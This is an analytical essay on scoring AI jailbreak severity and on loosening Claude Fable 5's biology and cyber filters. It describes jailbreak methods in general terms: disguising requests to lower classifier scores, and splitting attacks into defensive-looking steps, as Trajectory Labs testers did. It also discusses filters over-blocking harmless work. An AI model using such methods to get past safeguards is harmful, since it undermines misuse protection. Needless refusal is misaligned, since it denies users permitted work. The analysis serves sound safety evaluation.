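Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. A jailbreak that provides only what those tools already offer gains the attacker nothing. The highest score, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the two.

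Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization measures how easily an attacker who already knows the technique can turn the jailbreak into a working attack. It scores low if the technique takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works with a single prompt or by the second try. This axis concerns skill at using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could be extremely useful to expert hackers but require so much prompt adjustment that few of them get it to work.

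Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets an intermediate score if testers can find it with standard red-teaming effort (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

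The discoverability rules can conflict. Amazon's technique of asking Fable 5 to fix code was arguably easy enough to find to earn the full score, but the confidentiality rule pointed to a score of 0 while only Amazon, Anthropic and the government had the report. The full score seems more sensible, since keeping a report confidential doesn't stop others from finding an easy technique themselves.

### From four scores to a level

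Anthropic adds the four scores and uses a table to convert the total into a provisional level, with the highest totals in CJS-4. It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

Adding the scores makes sense if each works roughly like a logarithm. Suppose every extra point, on any axis, multiplies the danger by some number k. The danger of a jailbreak with scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ is then proportional to

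k^(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the four dangers together.

This reasoning fails when the capability gain score is 0. That score multiplies the danger by k⁰, which is 1, so a jailbreak with no capability gain could still reach a high total by being broad, easy and public. One example is a well-known prompt that makes a model repeat hacking tutorials anyone can look up. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 whatever its other features. This is reasonable because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new doesn't become dangerous by spreading. Mitchell describes one of Anthropic's CJS-0 examples, a textbook database attack from common tutorials. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

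The provisional level is a minimum. Anthropic allows a grader to raise it if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger. In Anthropic's examples, a narrow or unreliable jailbreak might still expose a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, the developer might have no way to fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak might be much more dangerous when combined with another that hasn't been fixed.

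The grader is not allowed to lower the calculated level. There is a good case for letting graders use their judgement to raise it, because no formula can anticipate every danger. But if they could also lower it, a developer could downgrade an embarrassing finding after seeing the result.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software that records what a program does. An attacker could type specially crafted text into a field such as a search box, and when Log4j recorded the text, the server would fetch and run the attacker's code. The Apache project released a fix on 10 December 2021, according to the security company Rapid7.

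Anthropic gives three versions of a hypothetical example in which a jailbroken model does the same thing, finding the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The exact day would matter in a real case, because knowledge of the flaw would have been extremely valuable to an attacker before the fix came out. Afterwards, attackers could work out the flaw from the fix, so a model that found it would have helped them much less.

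Log4Shell still scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. This is consistent with the CJS-0 rating because CVSS measures how severe the flaw is on an unpatched server, while CJS measures how much the jailbroken model adds to the danger. A hospital that still runs the old version is in serious danger, but the model adds nothing to that danger today.

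A CJS rating should therefore include a date, and developers should recalculate old ratings. The ban on lowering a level presumably doesn't prevent this, since a new calculation would use new evidence about what other tools can do.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher gets a model to search commercial software for one type of flaw. The model finds flaws that other public models miss, but most of its reports are false alarms. The technique works on many companies' products and takes a day of careful prompting. The researcher spent three months developing it and reports it privately.

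The table scores this case at three points in time. For simplicity, every axis is assumed to run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The scores are rough judgements, and the totals are not CJS levels.

| Axis | After the private report | After a one-prompt version leaks | After free scanners find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | not scored |
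| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | not scored |
| Total | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 | CJS-0 |

Capability gain starts at 3 because the attacker still has to do expert work to weed out the false alarms. Breadth is low because the technique finds only one type of flaw, but above 0 because it works on many products. Another grader could easily score either one a point higher or lower.

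The total more than doubles when the technique leaks, even though the model and its flaws haven't changed. A leak could happen overnight, faster than a developer can usually deploy a patch, so a developer that gave the private report low priority because of its low total could have no fix ready. It would be safer to also score each private report as if the technique were already public, and use that second total to decide how soon to start work.

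### What a level commits a developer to

Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how to respond to jailbreaks, but it promises a specific response only for the most severe level, where it will take immediate preliminary measures. It monitors submission channels around the clock regardless of level. The fuller draft added the levels and scoring rules but no deadlines.

Even the commitment for the most severe jailbreaks doesn't limit how long Anthropic may take to confirm the severity, or say when a proper fix must replace a preliminary measure. It is also unclear whether every CJS-4 jailbreak would get the immediate response. Anthropic's example of a most severe jailbreak is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, but none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. A publicly shared prompt could therefore reach CJS-4 before it had harmed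 anyone.

The scale also leaves out the resources a response would need and the effect it would have on legitimate users, both of which were in Anthropic's 2025 list of considerations. Leaving them out of the grade is an improvement, because they don't change how dangerous a jailbreak is. But the developer still has to weigh them when it chooses a response, so it can't decide what to do from the level alone.

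### Comparison with the CNAS axes

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's first outline. His have no numerical scores.

| What the axis describes | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unblocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How long and complex a task it works on | No separate axis | Depth |
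| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Hayum's depth axis runs from a single question and answer, through longer conversations, to long agentic tasks. When Britain's AI Security Institute extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single answers to agentic work, the jailbreak would have moved from the lowest step on this axis to the highest. Its CJS score would rise only if the grader judged that agentic work increased its capability gain, breadth or ease of weaponization. The score probably would rise, but a separate axis for depth would make the change harder to overlook.

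Universality also has a wider scope than breadth, which counts only offensive cyber tasks. Hayum distinguishes between jailbreaks that work on one prompt, on many prompts in one field, and on many prompts in several fields, such as hacking and biological weapons.

A larger difference is that Hayum would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency grade each jailbreak, and the government would then choose a response. The options range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. The government could also protect likely targets in ways a developer mostly can't by itself, such as helping companies secure their systems against the attacks the jailbreak makes easier.

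### Lessons from CVSS

Anthropic cites CVSS as a model for its scale. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to repair software flaws, but the scores turned out to be a poor guide. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, one study found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

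The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because it compares the jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, but it doesn't include evidence of actual use. For software, a separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A developer could do something similar for jailbreaks by searching its stored traffic for the technique.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can change a company's live systems. The setting matters less when someone jailbreaks a public model to get help with hacking, because the attacker supplies the tools and chooses the target. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 would still need to consider what the model can do in that product, and Resilient Cyber expects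 that most companies won't bother, as happened with CVSS.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The CJS scale is still an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released version 1.0 of a closely related Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it is meant to work across companies, many of which already have their own rating systems. Kumari adds in *Explained* that it should help developers identify which vulnerabilities need attention.

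The Forum's four components are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They measure much the same things as the CJS axes, under slightly different names. Each runs from 0 to 3. The first two make up a severity score and the other two a likelihood score, and the sum of these scores gives a rating from low to critical.

The Forum's version defines the top score for capability gain differently, however. A 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 on CyberGym. The comparison is more objective than deciding whether an answer is expert-level. But few outsiders have a copy of a model without safeguards, so they would usually need the developer's help to make the comparison.

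A score of 0 for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline, a service people can already buy on the black market. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still do harm. The developer should still handle it under its usual policies.

Neither scale is ready for use as a standard. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework in the meantime.

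### Who should set the grade

Developers have an interest in giving their own models' jailbreaks low grades. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading companies before release. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that the companies listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the scale as a bid to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's jailbreak was minor.

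A published formula helps somewhat, because anyone with the same evidence can recalculate the grade. The ban on lowering a level also helps, but it applies only after the grader has scored the axes, so a developer that wanted a low grade could still give capability gain a 0.

The rating for the technique in Amazon's report would depend heavily on the capability gain score. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would imply a capability gain of 0 and a rating of CJS-0, while anyone who expected the technique to achieve more on harder code would score it higher. Using the scale would have made that disagreement clear, but neither side could have settled it by calculation.

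Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent organisation take over the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. That project's founding members include Resilient Cyber's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A neutral owner would make the rules more credible but wouldn't stop developers from applying them leniently. Government graders would avoid that problem, but they can have motives of their own, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

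It may be enough for an outside tester to set only the capability gain score. The tester could base it on a comparison of the jailbroken model with other tools on tasks of varying difficulty, and publish the results without the prompts. Small errors in the other three scores matter less, and the developer often has the best evidence for those scores.

### Extreme scores and shared dangers

Adding scores can hide an extreme score on one axis. If every CJS axis runs from 0 to 4, a secret, laborious technique that finds one catastrophic flaw might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, the same total as a jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case, but only if the grader decides to use it.

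Overrating a jailbreak is harder to correct than underrating it, because developers may not lower a level. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that barely helps attackers could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while one that gives experts powerful new abilities, but is narrower and harder to use, might score 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. The first could deserve the higher grade if thousands of people would misuse it. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep a grade that was too high. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum deals with both errors by using capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should keep a nearly useless jailbreak from rating too high and a very powerful one from rating too low.

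A more basic objection is that a danger scores lower when several companies' models pose it. Suppose two companies each have a model that can find the same serious flaws, and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can use the other one. Both jailbreaks would then score 0, and neither company would have much reason to fix its model.

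Other scoring systems treat shared weaknesses as worse. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25·V + 0.15·M + 0.30·R + 0.30·F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of subjects on which the technique works, and F is the average fidelity of the answers. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%. It scores 6.95. If it affected every company and model, its score would rise to 8.4.

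The two approaches suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to patch a jailbreak should consider what the patch would achieve, which is little if attackers can switch to an equally capable model. A government or an industry body should worry more about a jailbreak that works everywhere, because no single company can fix it. Models can differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post from FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four leading models. The two weakest had hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, covering cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon, while the two strongest had none.

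Anthropic could remove much of the problem by counting only what other models will do without a jailbreak. Its draft compares jailbreaks with publicly available resources but doesn't settle whether those include a competitor's jailbroken model. Under the narrower rule, neither company in the example could excuse jailbreaks of its own model by pointing to jailbreaks of the other's. An openly available model that finds the same flaws on request would still, rightly, reduce the score.

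### Misuse outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyber misuse, a limit that Hayum's axes don't have. Anthropic even leaves out some online crime, such as fraud that involves no malware. A jailbreak that also unblocked help with biological weapons would score no higher for it, so its CJS rating could badly understate the danger.

The four CJS axes would mostly make sense for biology, but the scoring rules would need rewriting. Breadth might deserve more weight, because building a weapon takes so many steps. The rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring would still be logical, but the Log4Shell example would be less reassuring, because defenders could scan for Log4Shell and install the fix once everyone knew about it. Hospitals would have no comparable fix for a pathogen that many people knew how to make, so a developer would need much better evidence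 before rating a biological jailbreak as informational.

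## Loosening filters after users complain: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

A severity grade does not measure how much harmless work a filter blocks, and Fable 5's filters blocked a lot of it. After users complained, Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August 2026 and the cyber filter in September. It published much better evidence that the cyber filter still caught harmful requests than it did for the biology filter.

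### Why Anthropic set a wide safety margin

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which lets it catch harmful ones that its classifier scores too low. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less effective. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful ones normally score above 70, and a disguise lowers any score by 10. If the filter blocks requests above 65, a disguised harmful request that would have scored 72 scores 62 and gets through. If the threshold is 50, the filter still blocks that request, and the disguise works only for requests that would have scored between 50 and 60, which are probably harmless.

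Anthropic widened the safety margin of Fable 5's filters so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner. It blocked almost all biology requests. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, the underlying model did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A request's purpose also can't be inferred from its subject, since makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

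The alternative to blocking biology was to delay the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The biology update came 59 days after the launch, so biologists would have gone without the model for about two months either way, while people in other fields gained from the early release. This is a good argument for temporarily blocking a whole subject, but a weaker one for the cyber filter, which interrupted programmers doing the kind of work that Anthropic advertised.

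### What users reported

The blocked biology questions became a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Other complaints had no obvious connection to biology. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* says that he had typed only "hello!" in his example. The greeting alone is unlikely to have triggered the switch, so the cause was probably something else that Claude Code sent with it. User complaints are a good way to find faults like this because testers might never think to check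 for them.

Security work also went to Opus 4.8. An article reposted on longform.social suggests, based on one person's early tests, that the classifiers might be detecting the subject of cybersecurity instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones. The June classifier then caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

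Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is only an upper limit on how often the filters were wrong. It is also an average over all users. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted every one of them, the model would be useless for biology, but the average could still be below 5%.

Benchmarks give some evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, while the generally less capable Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, which may explain part of the gap.

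### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic first rewrote the constitution, the written rules that guide the classifier's training data, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then updated the training data and retrained the classifier. Retraining can teach a classifier to distinguish a patient's question about lab results from a question about modifying a virus, which raising the threshold can't do.

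In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The drop in total fallbacks depends on the share that concerned biology, which probably varies a lot between products. If biology caused 60% of fallbacks in a chat app and 10% in a coding tool, total fallbacks would fall by 51% in the app and 8.5% in the tool.

Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The rules require the classifier to block these researchers' work, so making it more accurate wouldn't help them. They need an exemption, and Anthropic has set up a verification programme for life scientists.

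Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. But it gives no detection rate from before or after the change, so it hasn't shown that the new classifier detects harmful biology requests as well as the old one did. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show this either, because a filter that misses more harmful requests also produces fewer fallbacks. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150, which is an 85% drop. Those 150 could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 60 of them.

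In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That measures the benefit to users more clearly, but it still doesn't measure how much harm the filters miss.

### A better filter or a looser rule

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with 60% fewer cyber false positives, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The announcement attributes this partly to a new rule that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It also says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, a count that would include correct blocks as well as false positives.

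A looser rule reduces blocks without making the filter any more accurate. If a school decided that the homework assistant could give finished answers in geography, the assistant would block fewer pupils immediately, but its filter would be no better at recognising finished answers in other subjects. To separate the two effects, let v be the share of the old blocks that fell on work the new rule permits. If the filter now allows all of that work and total blocks fall by 60%, the reduction among the remaining blocks is

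a = (0.6 − v) / (1 − v)

| Share of old blocks on newly permitted work (v) | Reduction among the other blocks (a) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% |

The announcement doesn't give v, but a separate test suggests that the new rule wasn't the only cause. Anthropic sampled cyber traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and responding to attacks. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The old rules already allowed this kind of work, so the new permission shouldn't explain much of the drop.

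Anthropic also uses "false positive" inconsistently. In June, it counted harmless requests in the safety margin as false positives. In Fable 5.1's system card, a false positive is a use "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests in the margin. The narrower definition would make a filter look more accurate even if it blocked the same harmless requests.

### Vulnerability discovery after the June dispute

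In July, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Fable 5.1 may search any source code, the code programmers write, for flaws. Requests to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, still go to an Opus model, because Anthropic considers searching binaries more often an attacker's technique. The new boundary is easier to enforce, since a classifier can recognise a binary, but it does less to protect open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

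The June dispute was mainly about finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by blocking Amazon's technique, but within three months it was letting users ask the model directly to find vulnerabilities.

The reversal fits Anthropic's view that the June finding was minor but doesn't prove it, because the alternatives had improved since June. Opus 5, released in the meantime, already searched source code for anyone who asked. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) found flaws in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5 and 80.0% for the original Mythos 5. The test used software with known crashes, so it might not reveal differences on harder flaws.

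Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into attacks. When Anthropic gave the models known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. It makes sense for Anthropic to allow discovery but still block exploit development, because that is where the new model adds most to an attacker's abilities.

### Whether the cyber filter still caught attacks

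Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber filter in several ways, and it got a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. That is reassuring, but a perfect score can't show whether a newer version is slightly worse on harder cases.

Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in a more demanding, automated test. An attacking AI model had up to 400 calls to make Fable 5.1 complete a harmful task, such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could see which requests the filter blocked and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it also ran the revised test on the older models.

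Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours trying to break the filter and found no universal jailbreak. They got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those ten they finished the exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, though it doesn't report testing this.

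In the remaining case, Fable 5.1 found and patched a vulnerability. Anthropic says its policy permits this, but in June a similar result was treated as a bypass. A looser rule can therefore reduce the number of recorded jailbreaks and false positives even if the model's answers stay the same. To compare versions fairly, a developer should score both versions under the old rules and again under the new ones.

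### What complaints leave out

Developers can't use complaints to judge whether loosening a filter is safe, because successful attackers don't complain. Complaints will probably fall after the change whether or not more attacks get through. Sangfor hears about some missed harm from its business customers, but someone using Fable 5 privately has little reason to report it.

Developers also can't learn about every false positive from complaints, because users who switch to another company stop complaining and nobody can report a block they don't notice. At launch, Anthropic hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Users couldn't check that claim. Anthropic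 later made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Even visible model switches can be easy to overlook. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so someone who received a mediocre answer from Opus 4.8 could easily have blamed Fable 5.

### Audits and retests

Random audits would correct much of this bias. Attacks are so rare that an ordinary sample would contain few, but a developer that has just changed a filter can narrow the search by running the old and new versions on the same traffic and auditing the requests that only the old version blocks. Any harm that the change newly lets through must be among those requests.

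In the earlier example, at least 850 requests would fall into this group. If reviewers read a random sample of 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that the harmful share was below about 1%, or eight to nine requests in 850. That might be acceptable for minor cybercrime but not for biological weapons, where a developer would want to read all 850.

The developer would also need a random sample of traffic that neither version blocked, since both may miss the same attacks. Anthropic's audit of vulnerability searches doesn't provide one because it used traffic that the company's monitoring probes had already flagged. A language model graded the audited traffic, so people should check some of its labels.

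Developers should retest with old attacks after every change, including changes meant only to help legitimate users. They should also write new attacks that imitate the requests a loosened filter now allows, because attackers can disguise harmful requests the same way. After the August update, for example, an attacker might present a dangerous virology question as a request to interpret a patient's lab results. Anthropic's August post reports no results from either kind of test.

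Auditing what a loosened filter has let through also depends on stored traffic, so Anthropic will need business customers' help once those customers hold their own monitoring data.
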